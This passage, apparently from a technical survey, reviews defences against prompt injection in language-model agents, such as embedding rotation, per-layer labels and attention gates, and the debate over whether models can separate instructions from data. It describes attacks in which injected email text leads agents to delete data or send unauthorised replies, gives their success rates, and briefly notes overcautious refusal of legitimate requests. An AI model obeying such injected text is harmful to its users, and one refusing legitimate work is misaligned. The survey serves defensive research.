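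Class vectors did not consistently outperform the comparison models. On Llama 2 13B, they lowered the success rate of the same four attacks only from 45.3% to 44.2%, whereas Wu and colleagues had found a drop of almost 16 points. The training data and prompts differed between the two studies, and it is unclear which difference matters.

Tool use is a more serious problem. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, adapted the rotation to gpt-oss-20b and tried several ways of training it. The best version completed 9 of 95 ordinary AgentDojo tasks (about 9%), compared with 63% for the original model. In most failures, the agent never made a working tool call. The training data alone don't explain the loss, because with a light form of fine-tuning, the model completed 64.2% of the tasks without the rotation and 8.4% with it. This problem could not have shown up in the original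 experiments, which covered only single questions and answers.

### Readable at the first layer, but is it used?

*ASIDE* trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. In half of the prompts, the data was replaced with a randomly chosen instruction, so wording was a poor guide to a token's class. The comparison model needed several layers before a probe could separate the two classes reliably. With the rotation, the probe was 100% accurate on the embeddings, before the first layer, and the classes remained easier to separate than in the other models.

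A perfect probe score at the start confirms only that the software has added the label to the model, and later layers might not use it. Class vectors also gave 100% at the start, but their probe accuracy later fell to about the level of the comparison model, and they did not consistently improve separation. The rotated Llama model had a perfect probe score but still answered about 17% of the questions it should have treated as data.

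The researchers next looked for a direction that marks instructions by fitting a classifier at layer 15 to separate instructions from other text. They then applied it to 1,000 prompts with a question planted in the data. In the comparison model, the direction was active on 12% of data tokens and 39% of the planted question's tokens. With the rotation, these figures fell to 5% and 15%.

Part of this drop may come from how they fitted the classifier. For the rotated model, the examples of other text were rotated, so the classifier could have learned to detect the rotation as well as the wording. It cannot have relied on the rotation alone, because then it would have been inactive on the planted questions too.

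An intervention gives better evidence that later layers use the signal. The researchers kept the model and prompts the same but replaced the rotated embeddings of each planted question's tokens with the normal ones. The model then answered the planted questions almost twice as often. This is activation patching at the input, and it meets the test for causal separation in one direction.

The experiment had no control that changed the embeddings in some other way, though a random change would be more likely to stop the model from answering than to make it answer. The researchers also didn't run the reverse test of rotating the employee's request to see whether the model stops obeying it. The swap doesn't identify which layers use the signal.

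A model might learn to undo the rotation in its early layers and then work as before. To check, the researchers compared the last token's activations in the rotated and comparison models. Their cosine similarity started near 0, reached 0.8 at layer 8 and ended at about 0.7. With class vectors, the similarity rose above 0.9. The rotation therefore has a lasting effect, but this comparison can't show that the remaining difference carries information about the source.

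### Repeating the signal at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, proposed that a label added only at the input loses its effect on the way through the model. The fall in probe accuracy with class vectors fits this idea. Their method adds a label vector again at every layer:

x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + sⱼ[kᵢ]

Here xᵢⱼ is the activation of token i at layer j, kᵢ is the token's class, and sⱼ is layer j's own small table of vectors. The three classes are system and user text, data, and the model's own response. The tables add about 400,000 parameters to Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.005% of the model.

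They trained models on attack examples with each kind of label. Simple attacks almost never worked on any of them, so those tests could not rank the methods. The table gives results for a much stronger attack, in which the attacker uses the model's weights to optimise 100 tokens placed before the injected instruction. The defended models were trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Model | No defence | Special tokens | Class vectors at the input | Vectors at every layer |
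|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.5% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Repeating the signal helped on every model, though only slightly on the largest. With training on correct answers alone, the attack succeeded more often on the two larger models (22.6% and 11.3%), even though the attacker had a quarter as many optimisation steps. The size of the label vectors also matters. Qwen's activations are much larger than Llama's, and the defence worked poorly on Qwen until Kariyappa and Suh made the initial vectors five times larger. They measured attack success and answer quality but did not probe the layers, so their results only indirectly support the idea that the signal fades.

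### Labels for a frozen model

Fine-tuning a whole model on a narrow set of examples can damage its other abilities. In *Semantic Overlays*, Penman (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small networks that edit the activations of marked tokens at every layer but the first. Each edit depends on the activation it changes. The training target is the answer the same model gives without the injected instruction.

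On Qwen3.5-9B, marking the data raised the separation score from 24.3% to 98.8% and utility from 92.5% to 93.1%. Penman corrected the scoring, which had counted short answers that appeared inside unrelated words, but the original scoring still gives 97.2% separation. Fine-tuning the weights on the same data gave similar separation but only 64–80% utility. Adding one fixed vector per layer, much as Kariyappa and Suh do but on a frozen model, gave 98.4% separation and 92.9% utility. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training an edit for the marked tokens rather than from the edit's complexity. On one harder test, however, the fixed vectors let through 13.1% of attacks, compared with 6.4% for the more complex edit.

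Penman also tested whether the model can read such marks by asking it about them. With marks trained to mean "underlined in blue" and similar phrases, the model returned exactly the marked words in 99.5% of cases. When code carried a mark for the wrong programming language, such as a Python mark on code in another language, and the model was asked which language the code was in, it always gave the one in the mark. This matters because writing style often outweighs the role tag in ordinary models, and the result shows that a mark from outside can outweigh the text. But Penman trained these marks for programming languages and visual styles, not for speakers.

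The model could also quote all 500 test passages exactly with the anti-injection mark on them, so the email agent should still be able to read the delivery date.

### Changing what attention can reach

Two other designs act on attention. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) label each token as coming from the operator, the assistant, the user or an outside source. They add a vector for the token's class at the input. At every layer, they also add a learned number to each attention score, based on the classes of the two tokens involved. This number is strongly negative when the assistant's tokens attend to outside text and close to zero when the assistant's tokens attend to the user's. The researchers report near-zero attack success on four datasets and resistance to attackers who have the model's weights.

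Shilov and colleagues give every attention head its own gate for each pair of classes. The gate multiplies the head's attention weights by a number between 0 and 1 before they are scaled to add up to one. Suppose a head attends equally to the employee's request and the deletion order in the email. With a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the email, the request gets 1/1.1 = 91% of the attention and the deletion order gets 0.1/1.1 = 9%. Other heads can keep their gates for the email near 1, so the model can still use the delivery date. On gpt-oss-20b, the method trains only 18,432 parameters.

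With these gates, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 23.8% to 1.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 63.2%. Task completion fell more on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, from 58.3% to 41.7%.

Shilov and colleagues then rebuilt the role probes of Ye and colleagues. With the gates, the probes identified tool outputs much more accurately and gave injected commands lower user scores, as one would expect if the gates reduce role confusion. However, the researchers trained the probes on a model whose gates were already treating tool text differently, so the probes may have learned to recognise the effect of the gates.

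They also switched off groups of gates. Most heads had learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority attended to it more. In a test where the agent had to summarise emails and flag injections, the original model flagged 11.0% of the injections. With only the minority's gates on, it flagged 28.2%, and with all gates on, 3.1%. Every version followed fewer than 1% of the injections, so this test provides little evidence about obedience. But the results suggest that an email agent with all its gates on would ignore the supplier's order and rarely warn the employee about it.

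| Work | Where the signal enters | Training | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Vector added to the embedding | Whole model, with and without attacks | Fixed attacks, answer quality |
| *ASIDE* | Rotation of the embedding | Whole model, no attacks | Separation, fixed attacks, probes, embedding swap |
| Kariyappa and Suh | Vector added at every layer | Whole model, then attack examples | Separation, fixed and optimised attacks |
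| Penman | Edit of marked tokens at every layer but the first | Small added networks only, with attacks | Separation, fixed and adaptive attacks, reading marks back |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vector at the input, attention scores at every layer | Fine-tuning in two stages, the second with attacks | Fixed and adaptive attacks, answer quality |
| Shilov and colleagues | Gates in every attention head | Gates only, with attacks | Agent tasks, adaptive attacks, role probes, gates switched off |

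### Who supplies the label

All of these methods need software outside the model to label each token correctly. If a user pastes an email into the chat, the methods can't separate it from the user's own words unless the software can mark the pasted part. The labels are also too coarse for cases where the user wants the model to follow instructions in outside content. One AgentDojo task, for example, asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. If the list is strictly labeled as data, the model should not follow it, even though the user asked it to. Shilov and colleagues accept that this kind of separation suits only content that the model should process and never obey.

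Most of the tests distinguish only instructions from data, so they don't show whether a model would rank the developer above the user. *ASIDE* suggests using further rotations for more levels but does not test them. The gates of Shilov and colleagues treat the model's own output as trusted so, as with Russinovich's steering, the defence no longer covers a false delivery date once the agent copies it into its reasoning.

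### Attackers who adapt

The *ASIDE* experiments used only attacks written in advance, so they don't show how well the rotation resists an attacker who knows about it. Later work has tested such attackers. In one of Penman's tests, a language model that rewrote its injections succeeded on 10.8% of items, compared with 97% without the marks. An attacker with access to the model's weights succeeded on 72% of 50 items, and on 14% after further training against such attacks. These figures can't be compared with those of Kariyappa and Suh, because the attackers had different budgets and targets.

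Shilov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train attackers to rewrite injections. The best success rate on gpt-oss-20b was 97% without a defence, 85% with a leading defence based on fine-tuning, and 10% with the gates. The 10% came from an attacker trained against the fine-tuning defence, while the one trained against the gates reached only 3%, perhaps because it succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. An attacker with access to the weights could still reach 50% by using about three times as much computation as it needed against the undefended model.

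These attackers all found text that made the model respond wrongly even though the label was correct. Penman notes that text cannot create or remove a mark, but it does influence the activations from which the model computes its response to the mark.

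## The arguments over whether internal separation is possible

Sceptics make three claims, often without distinguishing them: that present models do not separate sources, that no transformer could, and that no separation inside a model would be enough for security. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) moves from the first claim to the second. It cites measurements in which some current models failed to keep instructions and data apart, even after prompting or fine-tuning, and concludes that separation "cannot be enforced inside the model", which is a claim about every possible model.

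The case against internal separation has four premises: all text arrives in one stream, trained models mix up a text's source and its style, a text's authority depends on the task, and security requires a guarantee.

### One stream of tokens

The first premise is that everything a model reads gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", as Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Older systems had the same weakness. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. The problem lasted until the networks moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Similarly, text typed into a form could run as a database command. Developers fixed this by setting the structure of a query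 before inserting the user's text. That fix does not carry over directly to language models, because natural language has no grammar that marks off commands.

Reserved role tags and rotated embeddings both carry labels that attackers cannot forge in text, although models use these labels imperfectly. This contradicts the claim by Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, object that attackers can include role markers in their own text. This is true only if an application uses plain text instead of reserved tokens as its markers, or does not clean its input properly.

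The nearest thing to a proof that no transformer could separate sources comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. It starts from a standard result about telling two groups apart:

lowest possible error = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of activations, and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. For single tokens the overlap is large, since words like "you" and "write" occur in both kinds of text. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary, the token frequencies of system prompts and user messages have an overlap (1 − TV) of 0.517, so the best possible classifier given one token without its context would be wrong about 26% of the time.

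A model reads each token in context, though, and the context includes the tags. For activations in later layers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. To support the assumption, they measured the distance between activations for system prompts and for user messages in Llama 3.1 8B. The distance rose from 0.61 at the start to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last layer measured. But a moderate distance does not establish an overlap, because two groups of points can lie close together without sharing any. The system prompts and user messages also differed in wording, so the measurement does not isolate the effect of the source.

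The theorem does not cover designs with a label that text cannot change and that survives through every layer. Pant and colleagues count *ASIDE* among these designs, which is questionable because its rotation fixes only the input to the first layer. The exclusion still matters because, even on their account, the theorem does not apply to some modified transformers.

### Source merged with style

There is strong evidence that style can outweigh the role tag in the models tested. Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an injection either by perceiving that the text has a role without authority or by recognising a kind of attack it saw in training. They conclude from the evidence on style that current models rely on recognising familiar attacks, which fails when attackers find new wordings.

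It also has drawbacks. A model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning may start to distrust its real reasoning. Ye and colleagues report that leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently by distrusting text of this kind. Similarly, a model that treats every upload request as suspicious is less useful to the person entitled to make one, and it shifts control from that person to its own judgement.

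Besides perception and memorisation, task relevance could explain why the email agent ignores the deletion order. Deleting a database has nothing to do with summarising an email, so the agent could ignore the order without knowing who wrote it or having seen a similar attack. This kind of resistance could work against new wordings, but not against an attack that fits the task, such as a false delivery date.

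The more direct reply is that models merge source and style because developers currently train them on conversations where the tag and the style nearly always agree. Role probes can still recover the tag from neutral text, so the information reaches the activations. Ye and colleagues do not claim that the problem is permanent, and they list "how can model design and training achieve clean latent separation?" as an open question.

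### Authority that depends on the task

A model that always identified the source correctly would still have to decide what each source may ask for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this depends on the whole situation. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The request is legitimate if the approval is real, but a defence that ignores everything in the email would also ignore a genuine approval.

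The argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may flow. For an agent, those conditions include what the user has authorised.

To test whether models respect the user's authorisation, researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, or only made a request or remarked that an automatic reply would be fine. The user asked either for a summary, in which case the assistant should send nothing, or for a reply. The table gives the share of runs in which the assistant sent an email. SecAlign is a version of the same Llama model with extra training against prompt injections.

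| User's request | Email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summarise | Claims permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply | Claims permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

Training against injections made the unwanted replies more common. But the false claim of permission added only three or four percentage points, so most of the failure had another cause. Some of these replies may also reflect leniency rather than confusion about who was speaking, because a note confirming receipt is nearly harmless and the system prompt allowed actions that fit verifiable company policy.

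A second result, from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, is harder to explain away. They searched for attacks that changed the apparent context, and 96.7% succeeded against an email assistant that had resisted over 99% of fixed attacks.

They also give an informal argument that no fixed policy can be right every time. It becomes exact if true and false claims of approval look identical to the agent. Let q be the probability that the agent acts on such a claim. Then

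share of false claims that succeed = q

share of genuine requests blocked = 1 − q

The two shares always add up to one, so no policy can bring both to zero. Avoiding this tradeoff requires more evidence, which could come from a record of approvals or from asking the employee.

This argument would apply equally to a human assistant with the same email and no telephone, so it is not specific to transformers and does not show that a model cannot track sources. In contextual integrity, the sender and the user's authorisation are separate items, so a model could represent both. Knowing the sender also narrows the agent's decision, because if the supplier writes that a director approved the deletion, the agent knows that only the supplier has said so.

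Delegation does not remove that advantage. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) states that when a user tells an agent to follow a document, the authority this gives the document "remains bounded by the user's task and governing policy". A model could therefore represent the document's source as fixed and its authority as something the user grants, limits or withdraws. Russinovich's steering direction seemed to track authority more than source, which hints at a difference between the two.

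### Guarantees for the worst case

Because an attacker needs only one wording that works, Pant and colleagues require that an agent's decisions about tools and refusals stay the same when someone rewords untrusted text without changing its meaning. Training covers only a finite number of the unlimited possible wordings, so good results in training cannot guarantee that an agent will meet this requirement for the others.

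That much is right, but it does not follow, as they conclude, that the requirement must fail for some wording. An agent that refused every tool call would meet it, even though it reads untrusted text. An agent that always obeyed the supplier's deletion order, however worded, would also meet it for that order. The requirement is about consistency, which an agent can have without resisting injections. In their tests on two models, five injection techniques changed the length and framing of the answers, but neither model carried out the injected request.

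Bhattarai and Vu make the narrower claim that if a system tells commands from data by the content of the text alone, some text will make it mistake one for the other "with non-zero probability". This condition is easy to meet, because sampling normally gives every possible next token some probability, so a model could call the deletion tool by chance even without an injection. They acknowledge that separation may occur in practice and argue only that training cannot guarantee it.

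*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another proof, about defences that act as a wrapper around a model. It proves that, under its assumptions, some inputs on the boundary between safe and unsafe stay there after the defence is applied. The paper also states the limits of this result. The theorem is "true but harmless" if behaviour at the boundary is benign, and a region of clearly unsafe inputs persists only if risk changes steeply enough from one input to the next.

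The history of attacks provides a better argument than these proofs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities and security groups, points out that attackers repeatedly broke defences inside image classifiers and have since done the same with language models. It conjectures that attempts to separate instructions from data inside a model "will always be evaded by persistent attackers". The evidence makes this a sensible assumption for system designers but doesn't prove it.

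Partial separation can still reduce the risk considerably. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If p = 0.1%, that chance falls to 10%, but a thousand attempts raise it to 63%. Real attackers also improve their chances by learning from failures, though each failure gives the defender another opportunity to notice them. As of its June 2026 update, the writeup by Ye and colleagues cites failure rates of 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.4 against one set of automated attacks. Even if these rates fell tenfold, a determined attacker would still have good odds.

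### Guarantees from outside the model

A guarantee can instead come from software that limits what the model can do. One of the first such designs was CaMeL, published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. One model reads only the employee's request and writes a small program to carry it out. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model with no tools extracts the content the program needs from the supplier's email. The software tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before any tool call. The deletion order cannot add a step to the program, but the supplier can still provide a false delivery date.

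Simpler rules can also come with proofs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an injection of a single tool call is harmless if, from the moment the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor blocks every tool the injection could use. One of the proof's conditions is easy to break, and the old injection can then work if the employee's next request restores the email tool while the supplier's message is still in the context.

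In *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), permission comes from a cryptographically signed grant, which no text in an email can forge. The model doesn't have to distinguish instructions from data, because instructions carry no authority. Untrusted text may still influence choices the grant leaves open. If the grant let the agent delete any customer record, the supplier might influence which one.

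These guarantees are only as good as the policy behind them. Users describe tasks loosely, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating those descriptions into exact rules as an unsolved problem. Models also mix their inputs, so once the agent has read the supplier's email, a strict system has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as possibly influenced by the supplier. Reliable separation inside the model would allow finer distinctions, but the guarantee would then depend on the model again.

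### Who holds which view

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a cautious version of the sceptical case on 8 December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that present models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. He considers it "very possible" that developers will never fully fix prompt injection, although they did fix SQL injection in databases. His reason is that a model only predicts the next token. That does not rule out separation, since a model could learn to predict different tokens after a user tag and a tool tag.

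David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own. He wants safeguards that do not rely on a language model and recommends a rule from an online discussion: while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a supplier's email would then have no access to the customer database.

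Schneier's position is less absolute than some of his phrases suggest. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem" and say that general safeguards are impossible with today's models. But they later write "We honestly don't know" about whether anyone could build a model that receives commands and untrusted text through one channel and is immune to prompt injection. In June 2026, Schneier's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) called the role-confusion work fascinating. The post quotes Ye and colleagues' prediction of "a perpetual whack-a-mole game", which they make on the condition that models do not achieve "genuine role perception".

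OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also describes firm guarantees as "challenging". OpenAI still expects to keep lowering the risk. It trains a model to find attacks on its browser agent, then trains the agent to resist them, and adds safeguards outside the model. This view is about managing risk and does not depend on whether a model could separate sources in principle.

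Security practitioners still regarded prompt injection as an open problem in 2026. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In August, OWASP's new list again ranked it as the greatest risk for language-model applications, despite few recorded incidents (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

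Zverev and colleagues are the most optimistic about changing the model itself. They present *ASIDE* as "a path towards a principled solution", in which the system's design rather than the text determines each token's role. Their results only partly support this optimism, since some attacks still worked. They regard protections outside the model as a separate line of work, not a competing one.

### What each claim needs

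Evidence about trained models is enough to support the claim that present models do not reliably separate sources. Much of this evidence comes from models merging a text's source with its style, and more comes from the success of adaptive attacks. The claim is true of models' behaviour, but it goes too far if it means that their activations contain no usable information about the source.

The fact that transformers read their input as a single stream of tokens does not prove that no transformer could separate sources. A proof would have to show that every possible way of using a label that text cannot forge must fail on some input. No such proof exists in this literature, and failures of current training cannot replace one. Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can follow only the real tags in artificial conversations. Whether a large general-purpose model can follow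 only the real tags for every input, and also act on them correctly, remains open.

The claim that no internal separation would be enough for security holds up best. It does not depend on the model receiving its input as a single stream, or on the model confusing source with style. A model that knew the source of every input perfectly still could not tell from this whether a claimed approval is genuine or a delivery date is correct. If security also requires a guarantee, good test results cannot establish one for a learned representation. A firm that accepts both points should restrict its agent's tools, but it would still benefit from a model that rarely mistakes the supplier's text for the employee's, because the agent's summary also needs protection.
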